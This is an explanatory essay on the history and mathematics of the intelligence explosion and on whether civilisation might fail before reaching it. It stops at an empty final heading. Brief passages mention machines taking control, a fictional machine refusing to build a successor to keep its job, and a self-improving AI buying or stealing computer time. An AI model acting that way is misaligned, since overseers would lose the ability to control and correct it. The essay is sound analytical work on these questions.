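# The intelligence explosion and the risk that civilisation fails before it

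## What an intelligence explosion is and what it means to fail before one

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each generation of minds designs a more capable one, at an increasing pace. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

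Good was describing what follows once somebody builds the first such machine. A civilisation could fail before building it if a war or a plague kills everyone, industry collapses worldwide, or research stops making progress. The chance of failure depends on how many years away the explosion is and how dangerous each of those years is.

### The loop and the threshold

An intelligence explosion comes from recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. A chess program that plays against itself all night gets better at chess but no better at writing chess programs, so its progress doesn't improve the way it learns. An AI that gets better at AI research can use that improved ability in the next round of research to improve itself further.

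Writers disagree about how broadly to define the term. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to any loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. By that definition the loop is already running, because AI systems help to write the code for their successors. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reserve the strong form of the term for systems that improve their own capacity to improve, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so. Under either definition, a loop can run without exploding. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a large gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner, because good ideas get scarcer, computing power runs short and each new system takes more work to check.

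The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the break in history that people expect to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the word in roughly this way in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for a point past which existing models of the future stop working. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense, in which technology changes faster and faster with unpredictable results, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion. Ord uses it only for a feature of a curve, which is that it goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential without doing this, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

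The question of who or what gets there first depends most on the threshold, the point at which improvement sustains and accelerates itself without further human research. John von Neumann had a version of this idea in the late 1940s. According to Zhang and colleagues, he held that machines below a certain critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above that size the process can become explosive.

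Where von Neumann used a size, current work compares two rates: how fast better AI adds to the supply of research labour, and how fast the remaining discoveries get harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a single number, r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of the total research ever done multiplies the effective AI workforce by 2^r, while the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, the workforce grows 2.8-fold and the next doubling takes about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long.

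That calculation assumes full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models research that still needs humans, with the number of researchers and the stock of computer chips held fixed. Progress can still accelerate without limit in this model, but only if the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the amount of research it gets out of each chip both grow fast enough. If only the output per chip improves, the tasks that still need a human limit progress. If AI only becomes able to perform more tasks, the same chips are spread across more work, leaving fewer for each task.

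In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) arrives at a similar condition using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

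It is therefore hard to tell how near the threshold is, because no particular level of intelligence marks it and the speed of progress is a poor guide. A rich laboratory can advance very quickly by spending more, even if its reproduction number stays below 1. For a while, a laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may look like one making normal good progress. Burtsev also finds that a system can cross the threshold and later drop back below it once the remaining problems become hard enough.

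Nick Bostrom's term "crossover" is close to this but not the same. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, crossover is the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. A system could pass crossover, do nearly all of its own development, and still improve more and more slowly because each advance takes more work than the one before.

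Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reach the threshold. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the case for an explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that AI research had not yet reached the threshold but was probably approaching it.

### Failing first

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion allows for failure. Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then superintelligence, which is about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include disinclination,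 deliberate prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war.

Civilisational failure is a narrower idea than Chalmers's defeater. It means extinction, collapse or permanent stagnation that stops humanity from reaching the threshold. A worldwide and lasting ban on superintelligence would be a defeater, but not a civilisational failure as long as the rest of science and industry carried on.

Extinction is permanent, but collapse, the loss of industrial civilisation worldwide with survivors, may not be. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, even after a thousand years, the collapse will only have delayed the threshold. Writers on existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, therefore use the word "collapse" carefully. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as an existential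 catastrophe only if it is global and irreversible, and Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, writes of "unrecoverable collapse".

Stagnation is a permanent end to technological progress without a collapse. Vinge described how it could happen if chips became so complicated that nobody could automate their design. Hardware performance would level off, and the intelligence explosion would never start. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. People living through stagnation could not easily tell it from a long pause.

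Ord's list in *The precipice* has unrecoverable dystopia in place of the stagnation listed here. He means a civilisation that is intact but stuck in a terrible form. The two categories only partly overlap. A tyranny that froze all research would be both stagnant and dystopian, but one that kept its laboratories open could still reach the threshold, however miserable its subjects. Vinge's golden age would be stagnant but, for a long time at least, quite pleasant.

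A civilisational failure happens before an intelligence explosion, so it is different from being destroyed by one. Vinge thought the human race could become physically extinct once superhuman minds exist, and Chan and colleagues warn that humanity could lose control of the systems that an explosion produces. In both cases, civilisation would already have reached the threshold.

A failure can involve AI and still come before an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that a state might strike first if it expects a rival to turn an explosion into a decisive military lead. If the resulting war ended industrial civilisation before an explosion began, civilisation would have failed first, even though fear of AI started the war. The same would be true if civilisation were ended by a plague that people had engineered with the help of an AI well short of superintelligence.

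### Background risk and transition risk

The risks of the two kinds of disaster also change differently over time. Background risk is the yearly chance that civilisation fails from causes other than superintelligent AI. Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The terms apply a more general distinction between the risk of staying in a state and the risk of leaving it, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom. The entry's example of the first kind is a large asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 because another year has passed. The risk from nuclear arsenals on alert accumulates in the same way. The risk from a transition begins only when the transition does, and waiting longer beforehand does not in itself change it.

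Background risk compounds. Write h for the yearly risk and suppose that it never changes. To last T years a civilisation has to get through every one of them, and its chance of doing so is

(1 − h)^T.

If h is 0.2%, to pick a figure for illustration, the chance of lasting 30 years is 0.998 to the power of 30, or about 94%, which leaves about a 6% chance of failure. Over 300 years the chance of failure is about 45%. This is less than ten times 6% because a civilisation can fail for good only once. Even with a small annual risk, then, the chance of failing before the threshold depends heavily on whether the threshold is decades or centuries away.

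A second number is needed for that distance. Let a be the chance that humanity reaches the threshold in a given year, provided it has not already done so or failed. In most years neither event happens and the race starts again the next January exactly as before. Only the year in which something does happen counts, and in that year the odds of failure against arrival are h to a. The chance that failure comes first is therefore roughly

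h/(h + a).

(The exact version depends on what one assumes about a year in which both happen. At rates this low the difference hardly shows.)

If h is still 0.2% and a is 10%, the average wait for the threshold is ten years and the chance of failing first is 0.2/10.2, or about 2%. If a is 1%, the average wait is a century and the chance is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If a is 0.1%, failure is twice as likely as success. If Thorstad's doubts imply that no threshold exists, a is zero and the formula gives 100%, because a civilisation that waits for ever under any constant risk above zero will eventually fail.

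The chance that civilisation fails first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If dangers and discoveries both came twice as fast, that chance would be the same.

Forecasts rarely give a yearly chance, but they are easy to convert into one. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Even odds over the 35 years from 1965 correspond to a steady chance of about 2% a year. With h at 0.2%, the chance of failing first is then about 9%. The century ended without such a machine, and any value of a derived this way is only as reliable as the forecast used.

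Uncertainty about a also raises the chance of failing first. Suppose an observer gives even odds to a being 10% or 1%. The chance of failing first is then the average of 2% and 17%, or a little over 9%. Averaging the two rates first and putting 5.5% into the formula would give 3.5%, which is much too low because most of the danger comes from worlds in which the threshold is far off. Anyone unsure of the distance should therefore worry more than their middle estimate suggests.

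All these inputs are illustrative, and both formulas hold only if a and h are constant, which is unlikely for either. The value of a was presumably close to zero in 1965 and rises as AI takes over more of the research that produces it. As for h, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a prominent claim that technology has raised the risk of catastrophe over history, and that humanity is now passing through a "time of perils" which will end in either safety or ruin. If so, h rises and then falls, and a single figure for it is at best an average over the relevant years. The exact shape of a matters fairly little. If the threshold were certain to arrive in 100 years, rather than at random with an average wait of 100, the chance of failing first would be 18% instead of 17%.

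A more serious weakness is that the two rates may move together. If the approach of an explosion tempts rival states to attack, h will rise when a does, and an estimate of h based on quieter decades will be too low for the years when an explosion is close.

Transition risk, q, applies only if civilisation reaches the threshold before it fails. The chance that it reaches the threshold and then suffers a catastrophe is q × a/(h + a). Suppose q is 10%, again only for illustration. If a is 10%, the chance of catastrophe in the transition is about 9.8%, five times the chance of failing first. If a is 1%, it is about 8.3%, half the chance of failing first.

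## How early Singularity writers described recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might escape human control is almost as old as the electronic computer. As Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described a mechanism. Once a machine is skilled enough at design, people can have it design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur. Good thought that machines would then take over every problem in science and technology, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

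### Good's machine and its price

Good (1965) drafted the better-known version of the argument in 1963 and set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In this version, the self-improvement loop begins only after people have themselves built an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far more intelligent than any human.

I. J. Good expected the step from human-level machine intelligence to ultraintelligence to be short. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor buy, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, and much of the later dispute is about how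 hard that step would be.

Some of Good's guesses about the machine have aged well. He thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and take instruction much as a child does. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied in one sentence that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, which is recursive self-improvement in its most literal form.

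Good wrote in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is hard to meet because the machine would have to be cooperative before people knew how to make it so. Gizmodo has pointed out that writers who quote the paper usually leave out its opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

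Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world, which another writer had put at £100 billion or more. He added that the machine might instead do harm on that scale. He also doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, before the machine existed. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his forecast that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

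The argument gives a reason to think that each machine can design a better one, but it includes no estimate of how much better or how long the work takes. It is therefore consistent with a series of improvements that get smaller and take longer each time.

### Vinge's routes and dates

John von Neumann described a break in history that did not involve recursive self-improvement. In a tribute published in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating changes in technology and ways of life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge quotes the remark and judges that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, faster progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.

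Vinge described four ways superhuman minds might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might do the same. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Most people considered only the first, but Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because a human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

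Every route except the biological one needed better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that machines as powerful as the brain were ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range. At the end of 2026, four years of his range remain.

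Vernor Vinge expected runaway self-improvement to be fast, by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that ran trials faster still to outpace humans in the same way.

Vinge also held that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument addresses only deliberate restraint, and a war that wrecked all the competitors' laboratories at once could still prevent the Singularity.

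Vinge expected that if the Singularity could not happen, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s and bring about a golden age, but hardware kept improving. He thought the Singularity might be impossible because single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, which would leave the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

In 1998 Vinge suggested watching software for signs of whether the Singularity would happen. He thought the effectiveness of a program might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that every attempt at a really large system would fail. He would bet on that outcome if engineers kept specifying exactly what a program does, but on the Singularity if they turned to methods more like biology and accepted some unpredictability in return for performance. Developers now train neural networks instead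 of writing out their behaviour, which is much closer to the approach he associated with the Singularity.

### Infinity in four years

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that smarter beings are better able to invent still smarter ones, and that "everything goes to infinity" as a result. The economist Robin Hanson objected that inventing them might get harder too quickly for that. In November 1996, Yudkowsky replied on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for technological optimists, with a numerical version of the loop (Yudkowsky 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*).

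Computing power doubles every two years. Suppose that this really means two years of work as the researchers experience it, and that one day the researchers are themselves programs of human ability, running on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. In years, the total is

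2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

However many terms one adds, the sum never passes four, so on paper computing power becomes infinite four years after the researchers reach human level. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times faster and 34 hours remain. After twenty they are about a million times faster and two minutes remain. (The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.)

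These researchers get faster but never smarter, and Yudkowsky claimed that speed would be enough. Vinge had called such minds "weakly superhuman" and thought they fell well short of true superhuman intelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. But human researchers already have such insights, so the comparison is a weaker objection to a fast copy of one of them.

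The physical world is a bigger obstacle, because thinking faster does not make a factory run faster. The twenty-first doubling would leave one minute to design, make and install a new chip. Suppose that manufacturing took three months of the original two years and could not be shortened. The first doubling would still take two years, the next 13½ months and the one after that a little over eight, but the doublings would settle at three months each. Computing power would then grow sixteenfold a year. That is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date.

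### When each doubling is harder than the last

Hanson had not said that improvement would slow down. His objection was that nobody knew enough to rule it out, and Yudkowsky's series makes it easy to see how much depends on this. Let each doubling need k times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long on the calendar as the last. If k is below 2, the series still ends, after

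4/(2 − k) years.

| k | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | The series ends after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | The series ends after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | The series ends after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Ordinary exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Progress slows down |

A runaway therefore requires k to stay below 2, which is the same as r above 1 in the model that Chan and colleagues use. When k is close to 2, a small error in it greatly changes how long the doublings take. At 1.99 the whole series takes 400 years, and at 3 the eleventh doubling alone takes 115 years. Yudkowsky had in effect set k at 1. Hanson (1996) replied the next day, under the same heading, that computing power is not smartness and that the claim of a doubling every two subjective years needed an argument.

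Hanson (1996) had explained why he doubted it two months earlier, in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. If progress in chips were very sensitive to the number of researchers, he argued, companies would hire many more of them, and if it were very sensitive to IQ, they would pay a higher premium for it. He thought that good ideas are plentiful and that the expense lies in the "grunge work" of trying them out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company stops hiring when another engineer costs more than the profit he or she brings in, and it may reach that point while more engineers would still speed up progress. A researcher made of software might also cost far less than a human one. Hanson conceded that AI would raise the productivity of mental work faster than anything before it, but he expected a higher growth rate, without the "flash" of growth that keeps accelerating.

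When Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the arithmetic in 1998, Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. He added that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky conceded that his series did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue for ever or that AIs would match the human rate. He said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He has since written on his website that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

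Yudkowsky kept the idea of a feedback loop but applied it to software. His "seed AI" starts below human level but can redesign itself. It does not need a human's all-round ability, only enough programming skill to improve the code that does the improving. Because rewriting code needs no factory, this loop could run much faster than one that depends on new chips. It could also start sooner, since Good's explosion begins with a machine far above every human, while a seed AI might begin one from well below human level. But as Hanson objected, such a limited program might also find a few easy improvements and then get stuck.

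That same year Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's essay from a dozen or so writers. Hanson himself argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, and computers had made engineers far more capable, but Moore's Law had not accelerated because chip design had become harder too. The futurist Max More expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not yet produced anything smarter.

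Vinge answered that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He still thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he thought, was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complicated software.

### One machine or the whole economy

By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about where recursive self-improvement would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson thought improvement would spread through the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts ("foom" is slang for an extremely sudden takeoff).

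Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped to make better tools, and bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three such bursts in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

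The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that a small group with a few big ideas cannot make a good tool alone, because it takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

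Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He used "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and did not believe the engineers would improve chips ten times as fast. So he conceded much of Hanson's point about tools, but left open the case in which the engineers are programs and the better computer speeds up their thinking.

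Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that let the winner of a technological race pull far ahead, for example when past wins make the next one easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Rivals stay closer together if they can copy one another, share standards or need one another's parts. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and proposed additions, many of which Hanson adopted. Hanson conceded that some past transitions had a single winner, since the present form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry had spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaks. But he was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs would build on their wins better than human teams with tools.

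The answer affects how easily a disaster could prevent an intelligence explosion. An explosion that depends on the whole economy needs factories, power stations and trade to keep working, while one inside a single program needs only enough computers and the electricity to run them.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reframed the debate over recursive self-improvement as a question about returns on investment. An AI uses its mental work to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much more mental work each improvement allows.

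Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and it corresponds to Burtsev's reproduction number. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Output grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If the neutrons that arrive at once had been enough to give the same factor, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

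An AI that needs a new chip factory to improve itself has to wait a long time for the benefit. Rewriting its own code, or buying or stealing time on existing computers, would help it almost immediately, and Yudkowsky expected a true intelligence explosion to begin this way.

Very poor returns would lead to what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If the gain from work is only the base-10 logarithm of the amount done, for example, a million units of work produce a gain of 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 units, for a total of 1,000,006, raises the gain only to about 6.000003.

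Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the same progress can look like diminishing returns on one scale and runaway growth on another. Chess shows how this can happen. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, graphs the ratings of chess programs, which rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. The programs' odds therefore grew exponentially, even though the straight line looks like diminishing returns.

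A multiplication factor just above 1 would produce an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows exponentially by reinvesting its discoveries, and in this scenario AI would gradually raise the growth rate without any single system getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair. Even this would be very fast, because Hanson predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year. Hanson based his calculations on emulations, computer copies of human brains. Yudkowsky objected that the calculations include nobody smarter than the people alive today, so they do not test Good's argument.

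Yudkowsky based his case for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. He argued that large gains in intelligence did not demand exponentially more effort, because natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have since invented everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind directly. This is a fair answer to More's remark that human-level minds have not yet produced smarter ones. It is less convincing as a guide to how hard the next step would be for an engineer, because the time natural selection took is a poor measure of the work a designer would face. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

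Yudkowsky also did not claim to be precise. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that his reactor would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody in 2013 understood thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for an AI, and Yudkowsky counted the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably cannot. He hoped for an answer to the rougher question of whether self-improving AI could become self-sustaining at all. Researchers have since begun to investigate that question by measuring the returns to AI research directly.

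## Why early writers feared that destruction would come first

Several writers who expected an intelligence explosion were unsure that humanity would live to see it. Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in *Omni* in January 1983. He argued that it makes it impossible to write realistically about an interstellar future, so an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between". The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage.

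Vinge meant the war as a plot device that would set technology back far enough to keep the world intelligible. But an author needs such a device only if civilisation would otherwise reach the Singularity within about a hundred years. On that assumption, the next century will bring either superhuman minds or a disaster big enough to prevent them.

In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, Vinge applied the same two outcomes to other planets. Nobody has found signs of other intelligent life, perhaps because civilisations exterminate themselves or because they become so strange that humans cannot interact with them. Vinge had come to lean towards the second explanation because he could see it happening to humanity. The lack of signs is poor evidence for either explanation, since a dead civilisation and an incomprehensible one might look much the same from Earth.

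### The nanotechnology deadline

By the late 1990s, some people who discussed the Singularity online feared molecular nanotechnology more than nuclear weapons. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. If a few escaped and kept multiplying, they might turn the living world into more assemblers, an accident known as "grey goo".

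Yudkowsky was more afraid of weapons designed on purpose. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), written when he was about twenty, he set out how to build a superintelligence before such weapons destroyed humanity. The plan relied on a seed AI. Open-source programmers would write its core, companies would pay for early versions as programming tools, and a new charity, the Singularity Institute, would fund the final project.

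Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. This definition is much narrower than civilisational failure. He counted a war that killed billions as probably "at least a partial failure", and he left out permanent stagnation because he was sure that if anybody survived, someone would eventually program an AI.

To work out which technologies could arrive first, Yudkowsky gave each one a date in "CRNS" (Current Rate No Singularity) time. This is when the technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on his list came first. The date for AI, for example, assumes that nobody has computers made with nanotechnology.

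The dates were his own best guesses. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's 1995 prediction of 2015 and adjusted it for later news. He gave the technology even odds of arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. His guess was 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

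Without a special effort, AI would arrive about ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought that money and programmers could speed it up enough to close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he ruled it out. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, but preferred 2005.

### Why deterrence might fail

Yudkowsky predicted that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how this would happen and could find no account of what the technology could do at each stage. He relied partly on Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen.

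Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that nanotechnology would end it. A factory that can copy itself lets a state multiply its arsenal quickly and cheaply, which gives each rival a reason to start before the other. Suppose two rivals can each double their arsenals every week. If one starts three weeks after the other, it will have an eighth as many weapons for as long as both keep doubling. Once large forces face each other at sea and in space, the side that shoots first also gains an advantage. New weapons might disable nuclear ones, and neither side could be confident that its own untested arsenal would let it strike back.

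In January 1999, Yudkowsky added on the Extropians mailing list that a state could develop nanoweapons with less visible warning than nuclear weapons and would gain more by using them. A nuclear power that felt threatened might attack while it still could. He thought defensive nanomachines might stop an accident but would always lose to a deliberate attack.

Gubrud and Yudkowsky proposed different remedies. Gubrud wanted arms control, inspections and eventually a single international security system, though he warned that this would take unprecedented cooperation. Yudkowsky assumed that in any large group at least one person will do what everyone else is worried about. He wanted to finish the AI first, and he advised his readers not to get sidetracked into politics.

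### Choosing between goo and a superintelligence

In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of "making it" at no more than 30%. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman, and he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. If the other 70% is all failure before the threshold, then by the formula h/(h + a), the background risk h is 2.3 times the yearly chance of arrival a. An average wait of 20 years for arrival gives an a of 5% and an h of about 12% a year, roughly sixty times the illustrative 0.2% used above. These figures are rough, because Yudkowsky thought most of the danger would begin when nanotechnology arrived.

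Given those odds, Yudkowsky thought even a dangerous superintelligence was the better bet, because it might turn out to be benevolent, whereas the goo would certainly eat people. His opponent on the mailing list, den Otter, thought he was overrating "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underrating minds beyond human imagination. Den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity and suggested taking refuge on Mars. Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony was impractical and that delay would greatly increase the chance of a war that killed everyone.

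*The Plan to Singularity* includes some made-up numbers for a choice of this kind. One action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. A more cautious action leads to war with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%. Yudkowsky doesn't say which is better. The answer depends on the remaining cases, 20% for the bold action and 35% for the cautious one, in which neither event has happened yet. Let v be the chance that these cases eventually end well. The chance of success is then

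0.50 + 0.20v for the bold action and 0.45 + 0.35v for the cautious one.

The bold action is better if v is below one third. At Yudkowsky's estimate of 30%, the figures are 56% for the bold action and 55.5% for the alternative. His rule for results this close was that if small changes to the assumptions would reverse the advice, this is the wrong method for making the decision.

### Insurance against losing the race

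Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, might set off a nuclear war. He did not expect it to kill everyone, and he thought Australia had a good chance of surviving. The war would set humanity back "ten or fifty years", and the survivors would face the same race again. Another member of the mailing list, Billy Brown, had argued that civilisation would rebuild and still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that the second race would go any better. He guessed that the industry behind nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that frightened survivors would turn against research on enhancing intelligence more than against nanotechnology.

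He proposed storing the basic insights and techniques of AI somewhere likely to survive a war, perhaps in Australia, and preparing a time capsule that could last a thousand years. This would help AI more than nanotechnology in the second race.

He proposed space stations where people could survive a nanotechnological war. The stations would have to support life indefinitely, grow into a society of reasonable size, stay out of the line of fire and exist before military nanotechnology did. He wanted engineers to design them in advance to shorten the time between the invention of nanotechnology and the launch. The timing would still be very tight, because the builders and the weapon-makers would be waiting for the same invention.

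Yudkowsky had more faith in designing an AI in advance for the extremely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Their sheer computing power might make up for a poor design, so the Singularity could follow almost as soon as such computers existed.

Yudkowsky did not think any number of wars and recoveries would change the final choice. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes another of his early essays, in which he borrows the phrase "The race between superweapons and superintelligence" from Mitchell Porter. He argues there that civilisation will keep changing until it either creates superintelligence or wipes itself out. The model with constant yearly chances gives the same result, but the argument fails if a civilisation can bring h close to zero by some other means, such as the security system that Gubrud wanted.

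Yudkowsky abandoned the plan in stages. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he marked much of the document as out of date, mainly because he now thought a small private team could build a seed AI. His website describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". By then he had changed his mind about how dangerous AI was. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that he used to talk like people who are deeply afraid that somebody else will finish first, but who don't see their own fatal mistake as a real possibility. He had since realised that even the best available project could get everyone killed.

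### From armies to individuals

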